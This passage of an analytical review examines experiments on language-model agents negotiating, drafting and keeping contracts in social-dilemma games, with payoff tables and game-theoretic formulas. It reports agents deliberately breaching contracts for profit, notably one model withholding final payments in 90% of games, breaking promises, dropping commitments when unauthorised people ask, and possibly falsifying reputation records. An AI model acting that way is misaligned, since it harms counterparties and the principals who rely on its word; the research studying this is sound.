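In the safeguards story, the two companies earn 92 points together if both work hard and 85 if one slacks. Without a contract, the self-interested choice is for both to relax their safeguards with high effort, which loses them 76 points together. A contract that takes them from −76 to 85 recovers 161 of the 168 points they could gain, or 96%, but it gets the same score as no contract.

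The theory predicts that this score will be 0% in an equilibrium where one agent works and the other slacks, and 11% (1/3 × 1/3) in the symmetric equilibrium, where each works hard a third of the time. The selfish agents scored 39% and 32%, so they reached the best outcome more often than the theory predicts for self-interested agents.

Payoffs are a better measure of the loss. In the prisoner's dilemmas, selfish agents under enforced code earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract. In the stag hunts, they earned 87%, even though they missed the best outcome in two out of three games. The stag hunts are the better test of the loss from hidden effort, because nearly all the agents contributed. The larger loss in the prisoner's dilemmas includes the damage from free-riding.

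Even these percentages depend on where zero is on the payoff scale. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem by using a scale that runs from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) measures hidden effort in more detail. In its game, an agent pays to gather information that mainly helps the next agent on its team. The paper separately measures how much the agents find out, what they pass on, how the next agent uses it, and what the team produces, so it can distinguish a small lapse in effort from a failed project.

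### How much depends on the instructions?

Under enforced code, agents with no instruction to be selfish or prosocial did much better than the selfish ones, reaching the best outcome in 87.3% of prisoner's dilemmas and 82.4% of stag hunts. Removing the instruction to be selfish therefore closes more than three quarters of the gap between selfish and prosocial agents.

An agent whose partner worked hard could have gained by slacking, and no contract could have detected it. The agents did at least as well under prose contracts that nobody enforced as under enforced ones. Without a contract, they reached the best outcome in only 9.2% and 28.1% of games. Agreeing on a contract seems to have mattered more than enforcing it. The wording of the prompts may have helped the agents cooperate. One prompt that Huang and colleagues publish quotes the unenforced agreement and then includes an instruction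 to honour the commitment.

Selfish instructions are appropriate for testing the theorem because it is about self-interested agents. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* gives its simulated traders a similar instruction, so that any cooperation reflects strategic calculation. The results are a fair guide to what happens when a firm tells its agent to care only about the firm's profit but, at least with these models, a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it is simply given a task.

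The test was easy for the prosocial agents, because they were told to maximise the group's total and were scored on whether they did. The prompt listed every payoff, so each agent could find the pair of actions with the largest sum and play its part. Their near-perfect scores without any contract show that the models can do this and will follow the instruction. The scores provide little evidence about agents with a milder concern for others, because Huang and colleagues tested only the extreme case in which an agent gives its own payoff no special weight.

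### Fishing from a shared lake

The fishing simulation comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which points out that even a purely selfish agent that plans ahead has a reason to leave some fish for later. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections and random regrowth. When GPT-4o agents had instructions to be truthful, 63% of groups with elected leaders lasted all six rounds, while no group without a leader did.

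In Huang and colleagues' version, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches at the same time, and the fish they leave then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishing ends. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons every month, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. That yields 600 tons over twelve months, whereas emptying the lake in the first month yields 100.

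The growth factor was always 2 in half of the runs and randomly either 1.5 or 2.5 in the other half. Huang and colleagues regard fixed growth as a case where a perfect rule could be written, and random growth as one where it couldn't. They also varied the number of prosocial agents from none to five. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 900 simulations.

Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by 119.6 tons, with a margin of error of 41.1 tons, and the lake's fish stock survived about four months longer. Prose contracts added roughly 30 tons. Contracts enforced as code lowered the catch compared with no contract, by 27.7 tons when the fish stock's growth was fixed and by a statistically insignificant 4.6 tons when it was random.

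Enforcement gave disappointing results because the agents set catch limits far too low. Huang and colleagues say such caution would be rational if the fishing went on forever. But even then, taking less than 50 tons from a full lake is wasteful, since the stock can't grow beyond 100 tons.

The agents renegotiated too rarely, whereas economists worry that parties will renegotiate contracts too readily. The agents could change their rule every month by majority vote, but they did so in only 12.2% of the rounds in which an enforced rule was provably inefficient. As a result, limits meant for an emergency stayed in place after the lake had recovered.

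Prosocial agents made the same mistake. In an example with random growth, five groups of prosocial GPT-4o agents fished under enforced code. All five lakes survived, but in three of them each agent caught only about a ton a month. Even at the slower growth rate, a full lake would have supported nearly 7 tons a month per agent. Selfishness can't explain this loss, because every agent had instructions to maximise the total.

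The total catch is better evidence of waste than the efficiency scores that Huang and colleagues also cite. Among selfish agents with fixed growth, they report efficiency of 0.84 without a contract and 0.65 under enforced code. That comparison is misleading because their formula measures the catch against what the fish still in the lake could sustain, so a group that emptied the lake in the first month would get a perfect score of 1.

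### Did random growth make contracts worse?

Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts and prosocial agents are substitutes when a contract can cover everything and complements when it can't. If so, prosocial agents should add more to the catch when growth is random, because a perfect rule supposedly can't be written for that case. They added 109.0 tons there, less than the 119.6 reported above, though the difference is well within the margins of error.

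Prose contracts added 31.8 tons with fixed growth and 30.3 with random growth, and enforced code did less harm when growth was random. These results contradict Huang and colleagues' claim that contracts "degrade" with random growth.

This is less surprising if random growth doesn't leave a gap in the contract. The enforcing program has access to the stock and every agent's catch each month, so the agents could adopt a rule such as "leave at least 60 tons in the lake". When they choose their catches, the agents don't know how fast the fish will grow, so they have no information that the contract lacks. In the theorem, the agents know the state but the contract can't distinguish it from others. The fishing results show that prosocial instructions help and that these models often write bad rules, but the experiments don't test the loss that the theorem describes.

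### How prosocial are the models without instructions?

Huang and colleagues also estimated λ, the weight an agent puts on welfare in addition to its own payoff. They used one-shot games with no hidden effort, no contract and no instruction to be selfish or prosocial.

The software dilemma from the first section shows how this works. Contributing costs an agent 6 and raises welfare by 12, whatever the other agent does. An agent with weight λ therefore values contributing at 12λ − 6 more than free-riding, and should contribute if λ is above 0.5. Since models don't always make the same choice, the method adds a second number, β, for how consistently an agent picks the option it values more. It also divides all payoffs by the largest one, here 18. The probability of contributing is then

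1 / (1 + e^(−β(12λ − 6)/18)).

If β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always picks the option it prefers. In most games, the value of contributing also depends on what the partner does, so the method solves for a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent's probabilities are those the formula gives in response to the other's. For each model, Huang and colleagues chose the λ and β that best fit its play across 30 scenarios.

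| Model | λ | 95% interval for λ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.10 | 3.28 to 10.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 4.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 7.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 9.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 2.30 |

Only GPT-4o appears clearly prosocial, but its λ is very uncertain. With its estimated β and λ of 4.10, it would contribute 77% of the time in the software dilemma. An agent with a λ of 10 and a β of 0.19, which cares more about welfare but chooses less consistently, would contribute equally often. Testing a model on many different games helps to separate concern for welfare from consistency, but not enough here. When Huang and colleagues raised the highest λ they considered from 10 to 20, the top of the interval for λ also rose to 20. They therefore treat 4.10 as a low estimate.

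The interval for GPT-5.4 mini looks perfectly precise only because the method rules out negative values of λ. A negative λ would fit this model's choices better, as if it put a negative weight on welfare.

The estimates also depend on how the game is presented. Huang and colleagues included the payoffs in the stories to steer the models towards rational play. Cobben and colleagues found that adding payoffs to a story lowered the share of best outcomes by 10.6 percentage points on average across 14 models, and by 15 to 30 points for several of them, including models in the GPT-5 family. GPT-4o hardly changed. When models saw only the payoffs, they chose the self-interested equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. When they saw a story without numbers, the share of best outcomes in that game ranged from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Some models would probably get a higher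 λ if they saw only the stories.

Another limitation is that λ and β have to account for everything a model does. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates altruism from a dislike of unequal payoffs, and imprecise choices from occasional lapses. In some of its tasks, the model divides tokens with a passive recipient, so its choices don't depend on what it expects a partner to do. In Huang and colleagues' games, by contrast, an agent might defect because it expects its partner to defect, so the accuracy of the λ estimate depends on what the method assumes about that expectation.

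Huang and colleagues conclude from the four values near zero that most of these models would not close the cooperation gap without prosocial instructions, but their own results with contracts are evidence against this. In the hidden-effort games, an agent whose partner works hard gains 2 by slacking for every 1 that welfare falls, so it needs a λ of at least 2 to keep working. All four models have a λ far below 2. Yet with no instruction to be selfish or prosocial, they reached the best outcome in 72% to 97% of these games under enforced code, depending on the model and the game. A λ estimated without a contract therefore poorly predicts how a model behaves once it has agreed to one.

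## How well do language models write and keep contracts?

No contract could have prevented some of the slacking in Huang and colleagues' experiments, because no enforcer could see it. But a better contract would have stopped the free-riding, and better catch limits would have left fewer fish unused. Avoidable losses like these come from the agents, which may draft a poor contract, misread a good one or break it. Two benchmarks from 2026, ContractSim and CT-Bench, help distinguish these failures.

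### A catering contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents ContractSim, in which two agents negotiate a supply contract in prose and then carry it out. In the main version, a customer with $200 wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The agents have up to 50 rounds to agree on prices, quantities and a payment schedule. The contract then runs for eleven weeks, in which six payments alternate with five deliveries. Nobody enforces it, and the agents can't talk or renegotiate after signing.

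Only the caterer knows the supply risks. In the hardest setting, mozzarella costs $1 or $3 with equal probability, an order for six units may bring only three, and up to two units of each stored ingredient spoil between deliveries. The caterer starts with $20, so a bad week can leave it unable to buy what it needs.

To score a contract, another model translates it into a constraint, a rule that classifies every possible history of payments and deliveries as keeping or breaking the contract. Each agent's policy determines its action given what it has seen so far. A pair of policies complies with the contract if it satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is 0.05.

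This allows for two kinds of incompleteness. If a contract promises "four dishes a week" without naming them, many pairs of policies comply. If it promises two pizzas a week and the mozzarella doesn't arrive, no available action complies. ContractSim mainly tests the second kind, because the prompts require agents to state every price, quantity and payment. The results are therefore a poor guide to how agents cope with vague contracts.

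### Deals that leave somebody worse off

Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol in all nine pairings of customer and caterer. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In the four settings with little or no randomness, every pairing's contracts benefited both sides on average. In the hardest setting, this was true of only 3 of the 9 pairings. The number rose to 7 in an equally random setting where the customer valued the dishes more and the caterer started with $40. Across all settings, 15.1% of contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal.

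In the hardest setting, a simple program found contracts that were good for both sides. It starts with an ambitious demand, lowers its target as the deadline approaches, and offers random variations on the other side's last proposal. Its forecasts are crude. As customer it treats every dish as certain to arrive, and as caterer it leaves out spoilage. The comparison with language models gives the program an advantage, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many different minimum demands and plotted only the best of its reliable contracts, whereas the result for each pair of models is an average of three negotiations. The program's results show that good contracts were possible, but it might not beat the models in a typical negotiation.

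In a supply-chain game simpler than ContractSim, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the first-best gains from trade, though they took 2.98 rounds on average where theory predicts 1.25. ContractSim is harder because an agent has to work out what a contract will be worth after several weeks of bad luck.

The agents also had little trouble with the arithmetic of a contract. Only 45 of their 1,403 proposals contained inconsistent terms. About 160 others exceeded the customer's budget, which the caterer didn't know. Customers' proposals were feasible at least 96.5% of the time, while caterers' rates ranged from 69% to 89%. The caterers' not knowing the budget probably explains most of that gap.

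The more serious weakness was that the agents left out contingency clauses, which say what happens if something goes wrong. Suppose a caterer has a 90% chance of making each delivery in full. If any shortfall breaks the contract, the chance of completing all five deliveries is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A rollover clause lets the caterer make up a shortfall with the next delivery, provided that it doesn't fall short twice in a row or on the last delivery. If catching up doesn't make the next delivery harder, the chance of completing the contract rises to

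0.59 + 0.26 + 0.02 = 0.87,

where the terms are the chances of no shortfall, one permitted shortfall and two permitted shortfalls.

None of the contracts the models negotiated under the ordinary prompts had such a clause. When the prompts suggested contingency clauses, the agents added more of them, but their contracts were hardly more likely to succeed. The agents evidently had trouble choosing the right clauses, even when they knew one might help.

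Even a language model that drafts perfectly can't solve the problem of hidden action through wording alone. If the caterer orders six units of mozzarella and receives three, the customer sees the same shortfall as if the caterer had ordered three and received them all. A clause that excuses bad luck therefore also excuses careless ordering, unless the caterer can prove what it ordered.

### Breaking a contract for profit

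To study breach separately from drafting, Sajja and colleagues gave the agents 180 ready-made contracts. They paired each agent with a program that kept the contract until the agent broke it and then stopped cooperating. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first. The last three columns give the percentage of breaches due to each cause.

| Model and role | Games with a first breach | Deliberate | Poor planning | Misread terms |
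|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27.2% | 89.6 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44.4% | 96.3 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, customer | 90.0% | 94.9 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 41.7% | 89.3 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 16.1% | 27.6 | 65.5 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, caterer | 28.9% | 50.0 | 31.8 | 18.2 |

The causes are rough estimates, because a single model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned them in one pass through the agents' reasoning and actions. It also had no usable reasoning for 63 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 162 breaches as a customer. The difference between the roles still makes sense, because a customer only has to pay and can hardly break the contract through bad planning, while a caterer that intends to deliver can run out of cash or cheese.

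GPT-5.6-Sol usually paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. It broke 90% of the contracts, even though it met its obligations in 83% of weeks. This earned it an average of 366, compared with 344 for a program that kept its contracts. The difficulty of complying doesn't explain the breaches. In the settings with randomness, the models broke contracts about as often when the chance of being able to comply was 95% as when it was 55%.

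The agents had been told to maximise their own payoff, and these breaches served that goal because nothing in the game punished a customer for withholding the last payment. The problem was a lack of enforcement, not a gap in the contract. Both sides could see that the customer had not paid, so an enforcer with access to the payment records could have deterred the breach with a fine.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also found that models readily break promises out of self-interest. It tested nine frontier models in games where they announced their moves in advance. Agents can also depart from an agreement without deliberately breaching it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) counts an agreement as abandoned only if an agent publicly commits to something specific and then does something else without announcing a change. It classes misunderstandings about what the commitment meant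 separately.

In ContractSim, breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, when the agents were told not to break the contract first or that a breach could lose them future contracts with the same partner. With both instructions, customers' payoffs fell towards those of the program that kept its contracts, and caterers' payoffs fell well below the program's. Keeping contracts can't fully explain the caterers' losses, because the program kept its contracts too. The caterers must also have bought or produced less efficiently.

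The game did not actually continue after the eleven weeks, but Sajja and colleagues also work out when real repetition would make honesty pay. Let R be an agent's payoff if both sides keep the contract, T its payoff if it alone breaks it, and P its payoff if neither side does anything. If a breach ends all future cooperation, keeping the contract is worthwhile when the agent's discount factor δ, the weight it puts on the next contract relative to this one, satisfies

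δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

As a rough estimate, if T is GPT-5.6-Sol's average of 366, R is the honest program's 344, and P is the customer's untouched budget of 200, the threshold is 22/166, or about 0.13. Even a fairly impatient customer should therefore make the last payment if it expects to need the caterer again.

The models were better at protecting themselves than at keeping contracts. As customers, they stopped paying in at least 89.5% of the games in which a caterer broke the contract first. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 was slower to react to a customer who never paid, and lost about 20 on average before it stopped buying ingredients.

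The wording of the situation also mattered. Sajja and colleagues rewrote the hardest setting as a contract for hotel cleaning, with all sums multiplied by 100, and as one for hosting AI models, with all sums multiplied by 1,000. Across both roles and all opponents, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32% of the catering games, 44% of the cleaning games and 57% of the hosting games, although the researchers describe the agents' behaviour as qualitatively consistent. A breach rate measured in one story is therefore weak evidence of the rate in another, even when the underlying game is the same.

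### Code, prose and shared points

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts that enforce themselves. It uses CT-Bench, a game in which two players cross a board of sixteen squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player earns 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for every chip it has left, and nothing if it doesn't get there.

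In the main version, the players can't swap chips. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, and either can refuse when the time comes. Before the game, they may also negotiate a binding contract in one of three forms:

- **Code:** The contract lists the squares each player will pay for on the other's behalf, and a program transfers the chips automatically. A player that has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
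- **Prose:** The players agree on squares in the same way, but the contract is simply the record of their conversation. A judge model reads it at every move and decides whether the contract covers that move.
- **Points:** Each player may promise the other up to 20 points for reaching the goal. The promise gives the other player a reason to help, but doesn't oblige it to hand over any chips.

The judge, Qwen-3-235B, also turns negotiations over code and points contracts into structured terms, which both players must confirm. It keeps interpreting prose contracts throughout the game.

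The six models were older than those in ContractSim and were prompted to be selfish. Each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. The table gives the percentage of games in which both players reached the goal.

| Model | No contract | Points | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 46 | 55 | 76 |
| Haiku-4.5 | 82 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 95 | 99 | 62 | 94 |
| LLaMA Scout | 71 | 70 | 65 | 69 |
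| Qwen-3-235B | 44 | 49 | 65 | 80 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26 | 28 | 29 | 68 |
| Average | 60 | 62 | 57 | 79 |

Contracts written in code helped GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models a great deal, and the other models little or not at all. Most of the figures have a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between them are not meaningful. The advantage of code also depends on the risk that players will break their promises. In a version of the game where players swapped chips immediately, both players finished in 65% of games without a contract and 71% with a code contract.

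On the 20 boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and only 46% with a prose contract. Errors by the judge don't seem to explain why prose did worse than no contract. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among 1,155 moves that the judge approved. They don't report how often it wrongly refused a move, but the players received help on about 2.6 squares per game under both prose and code, so wrongful refusals were probably uncommon.

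The players needed help on four squares, so both kinds of contract were incomplete. Players with code contracts proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under prose contracts. When players turned down a further deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time with prose and 74% with code. They apparently thought the prose contract was sufficient when it wasn't. The agents in the fishing simulation likewise left bad rules in place when they could have changed them.

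On another 40 boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed Red's help. Code contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same, though a contract could have benefited both. In one published negotiation, Blue promised Red 18 points for help that required Red to give up one chip, worth 5 points. But both players scored more than they could have alone on only 10% of these boards with points contracts, 9% with prose and 6% with code. GPT-4.1 signed a points contract every time but never achieved this, so agents can evidently negotiate an incentive and then fail to act on it.

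Enforcing contracts helped GPT-4.1 when it was paired with an unreliable partner. Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of its 133 promises to GPT-4.1, which scored 0 when it moved first and 3.2 when it moved second. Contracts enforced by code raised those scores to 54.0 and 48.5. Haiku-4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1 without a contract, even though it had the same instructions to act selfishly.

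### Reading a contract

The judge in CT-Bench had to decide only whether a conversation covered a particular square. The translator in ContractSim had a similarly narrow task, and a manual check found no mistakes in the 159 final contracts. Translation is less reliable when the language is richer. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a language model turned English rules into formal logic. The system accepted four translations, three of which contained errors of meaning it had not flagged. Four translations are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that code can perfectly enforce a mistranslated agreement.

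Models can be very good at inferring what a contract leaves out. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described an event that would bring it into play, and asked lay people, experienced lawyers and language models to predict the missing term. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate of guessing. Lawyers got 59% right and models 88%. The models' predictions also changed when other terms of the contract changed, so the models weren't just reproducing standard clauses.

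But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. Accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had chosen something unusual. The test also uses only terms that the parties had thought of and written down. Arbel and Hoffman argue that models could probably recover many terms that the parties never wrote, but there is no original text to check these predictions against. Knowing that a contract requires careful work also doesn't help a judge establish whether the work was careful.

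A model's interpretation of a contract can also depend on how questions are asked. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compares asking a model several questions about one contract together with asking them separately. Some answers can improve while others get worse, so overall accuracy may stay the same even though many decisions change. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) varied the wording of questions about insurance contracts and concluded that training on large amounts of text is not enough to prepare models for this kind of interpretation. If a model settles disputes between agents, the side that frames the question might gain an advantage.

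### What stronger models might change

Drafting seems the most likely to improve. A model that plans better should keep more cash in reserve, notice when a contract covers three squares but needs to cover four, and foresee which shortages require a clause. It may still promise things it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies this problem in agents whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. For example, an agent can't remember a request until next week if it has nowhere to store it. More intelligence helps with this problem only if the agent checks what it can do before it promises.

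But a more capable agent may also be better at recognizing when breaking a contract is profitable. GPT-5.6-Sol was the most profitable customer in ContractSim and also broke the most contracts. Weaker models aren't reliably more honest, though, since the small Qwen-3-30B broke nearly all its promises in CT-Bench. An agent's instructions and the means of enforcement probably matter more than capability.

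Stronger models may also be easier to talk out of a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) placed agents in simulated workplace chats where several people could give them instructions. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to, even someone to whom they hadn't made it. Smaller models kept promises even after the right person had released them. Giving the agents an explicit rule about who may release a promise corrected the larger models' mistake.

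## What can make up for what a contract leaves out?

Better drafting would have prevented many of the failures in ContractSim and CT-Bench. It wouldn't recover the last point of welfare in the hidden-effort game, because no contract whose terms don't depend on effort can give both agents a reason to work hard. That reason has to come from outside the contract, and Huang and colleagues propose building it into the agents.

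### Agents that value welfare

As before, a prosocial agent maximises V = u + λW, where u is its own payoff and W is welfare. The larger λ is, the less its own payoff counts relative to welfare.

In the hidden-effort game, each agent gets 10 if both contribute with high effort. The table shows how much an agent gains if it alone does something else, how much this lowers welfare, and how large λ must be to remove the incentive to do it.

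| Instead of working hard, the agent | Own gain | Welfare lost | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| contributes carelessly | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| free-rides with high effort | 6 | 12 | 0.5 |
| free-rides with low effort | 4 | 14 | 0.29 |

The last column is the gain divided by the welfare loss. A λ of 0.5 is enough to stop an agent from free-riding, but stopping it from slacking takes a λ of 2. Slacking is harder to prevent because it does so little damage. If it reduced welfare by 0.1 instead of 1, preventing it would take a λ of 20, although the firms would then lose only 0.1 from it.

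Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the first best an equilibrium in every state if two conditions hold. The agents must be able to tell what the first best is, and any departure from it by a single agent must either lower welfare or leave welfare unchanged and bring that agent no gain. They calculate a threshold for λ for each possible departure, as in the table, and take the largest. A largest threshold exists because the game has finitely many states, agents and actions.

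The λ objective comes from Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, who call the smallest sufficient λ a game's selfishness level. They show that it can be infinite, for example in the tragedy of the commons. Holmström's team of two, who share the value of a program equally, has the same property. An agent in that team chooses an effort of

(1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ),

which gets closer to the efficient 2 units as λ grows but never reaches it. Near the first best, working slightly less costs almost no welfare and still saves the agent something. But a λ of 1 already raises welfare from 6 to 7.5, out of a possible 8. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much prosocial agents would help.

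### When altruism backfires

Huang and colleagues also prove that if the first best is an equilibrium for self-interested agents, it remains one when the agents have prosocial aims. Departing from it can't raise an agent's own payoff, and it can't raise welfare W, which is already at its maximum. Adding λW to the agent's objective therefore doesn't make departing attractive.

But prosocial aims can also create bad equilibria. Suppose agents A and B share files and can each upgrade to a new format. An agent that upgrades alone gains a little but breaks its partner's tools. The table lists A's payoff first.

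| | B upgrades | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A upgrades | 8, 8 | 6, 1 |
| A doesn't | 1, 6 | 5, 5 |

Self-interested agents both upgrade, because upgrading pays more whatever the partner does, and welfare is 16. If both agents instead have a λ of 1, A waits when B hasn't upgraded, because it values upgrading at 6 + 7 = 13 and waiting at 5 + 10 = 15. B reasons the same way, so they can get stuck at a welfare of 10, each waiting to avoid hurting the other. Both upgrading is still an equilibrium, so the cooperation gap is zero and doesn't measure this risk.

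Computer scientists have found the same effect in models of traffic. As Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, report, the result goes back to Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*. Each driver in their model adds noticeably to congestion, and delays rise in proportion to traffic. The worst equilibrium can then cost up to

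(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

times the lowest possible total, where α runs from 0 for selfish drivers to 1 for fully altruistic ones. The limit rises from 2.5 to 3. Chen and colleagues find that altruism also worsens the worst case when players share the cost of what they use. It makes no difference in another class of games, and it helps when every driver picks a single road from the same list.

Huang and colleagues reply that congestion games aren't social dilemmas, because the best road depends on where the others drive. That is correct, and the upgrade game isn't a social dilemma either, for the same reason. But agents that work for firms will face both kinds of situation, and their designers can't give them a λ that applies only in social dilemmas.

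Altruism can also do harm when only part of a population is altruistic. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) models roads that selfish commuters share with altruistic traffic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, where each car is a negligible part of the traffic. The worst-case harm from altruism is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it shrinks as the altruistic share approaches 0% or 100%. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) reports that the inefficiency disappears if everyone is altruistic, and that altruists can improve mixed traffic as well as worsen it.

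### One prosocial agent and one selfish one

In the hidden-effort game, pairing a prosocial agent with one that isn't is bad for the prosocial agent's owner. The table compares three pairings, with firm A's payoff listed first. "Prosocial" here means a λ of 2.

| | No contract | Contract enforces contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Both prosocial | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A prosocial, B self-interested | −8, 16 | 7, 12 |
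| Both self-interested | −2, −2 | 8, 8 |

(The last entry is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent works hard a third of the time.)

Without a contract, firm A's agent works hard even though its partner free-rides, because its work still adds more to welfare than it takes from firm A. Firm A gets −8 instead of 10. If a contract enforces contributing, the worst the partner can do is slack, which leaves firm A with 7. The contract cuts firm A's loss relative to 10 from 18 to 3, and a prosocial partner supplies the effort that the contract can't require.

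The fishing simulation gives some evidence of this protection. Under enforced code, selfish agents tried to exceed the catch limit in 28.2% of rounds, and the program reduced their catches to it. Huang and colleagues warn that without such a limit, a single defector can cause the fish stock to collapse.

The contract doesn't remove the firms' reason to send selfish agents. In both columns, a firm earns more by sending one, whatever the other firm does. With a contract, it gets 12 instead of 10 against a prosocial agent and 8 instead of 7 against a selfish one. The prisoner's dilemma is now between the firms choosing the agents rather than between the agents themselves. Huang and colleagues prove that in strict social dilemmas every agent does better under full cooperation than in the self-interested equilibrium, which here means 10 instead of −2. But that result compares all agents being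 prosocial with all being selfish, and each firm chooses only its own agent.

Tewolde (2026) makes a related objection in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. Agents on an open platform come from different companies and serve different users, so the platform's designer can't assume they have all received the same moral instruction. Competition may also drive out agents that are instructed to sacrifice payoff. When CoopEval simulated a market with no mechanism in place, users abandoned the one model that sometimes cooperated. Tewolde therefore prefers devices that make cooperation in each agent's interest, whatever its aims.

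An agent also has duties to its own principal. With a λ of 2, it will give up 2 units of its firm's money if its partner gains at least 3. It will still haggle over price, because a lower price saves its firm money without reducing total welfare. An agent that cares only about the total, like the prosocial agents in the experiments, wouldn't care what price it paid. A partner can exploit even an agent with a moderate λ by exaggerating its own gains. A firm might accept these risks with partners whose agents behave the same way, but it would need a way to know that they do.

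### Partners who expect to meet again

Repeated dealings can make hard work worthwhile for the agents without changing what they want. Repetition sustains informal agreements known as relational contracts, which *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) models as repeated games. These agreements suit effort that is observable but not verifiable, because the partner only has to see the careless code to respond by changing how it behaves next time.

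Suppose two self-interested agents work together on a series of projects, and each can see after a project how hard the other worked. Each agent works hard as long as both have done so on every earlier project. As in ContractSim, misbehaving brings a one-time gain and a loss every time afterwards, so behaving well is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least gain/(gain + loss). How patient the agents must be depends on what happens after one of them misbehaves.

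| Arrangement | Gain once | Loss per later project | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract; both defect after a lapse | 6 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Permanent contract; the offender must work while its partner slacks | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Contract for each project; no new contract after a lapse | 2 | 12 | 0.14 |

A permanent contract makes informal cooperation slightly harder here. It reduces the temptation from 6 to 2, but it also rules out the harshest punishment. The firms do best with a contract that either can decline to renew, provided they would then refuse to sign another one. After a lapse, both would earn more by signing than by returning to mutual defection, so the threat to refuse is open to the same doubts about renegotiation as the message games.

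Partners also need to notice slacking. If they notice it only half the time, the smallest δ in the last row rises from 0.14 to 0.25. Mistaken accusations would be worse, because they can end a relationship even when both sides worked hard.

A known last project usually ruins informal cooperation. Without a contract, self-interested agents defect in the last project whatever happened before, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the one before it, and so on back to the first. A contract that enforces contributing prevents this collapse, because it leaves two equilibria in which one agent works hard and the other slacks. The firms can toss a coin before the last project to decide whose agent works hard, unless one agent slacked earlier, in which case that agent has to. A well-behaved agent expects 9.5 from the last project and an offender gets 7, so slacking in the project before gains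 an agent 2 but loses it 2.5 in the last. If the agents value the last project at least 80% as much as the one before, they can both work hard in every project except the last.

Hadfield and Koh point out that human relational contracts usually also rely on money. One side can pay a bonus for good work, which is more flexible than ending the relationship. Training usually gives AI agents narrow goals, such as serving as many customers as possible, so they may not respond to a bonus. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need some form of money or record-keeping to serve the same purpose.

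Records matter most when partners change, since a new partner can punish only the behavior it can find out about. But a permanent record may lead partners to blacklist an agent for an accident, and agents may be able to erase or falsify it. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived players can manipulate their records, though players with medium-length lives can sometimes sustain it. When effort is hidden, the record would have to rely on the partner's report of how hard the agent worked, and the partner could lie.

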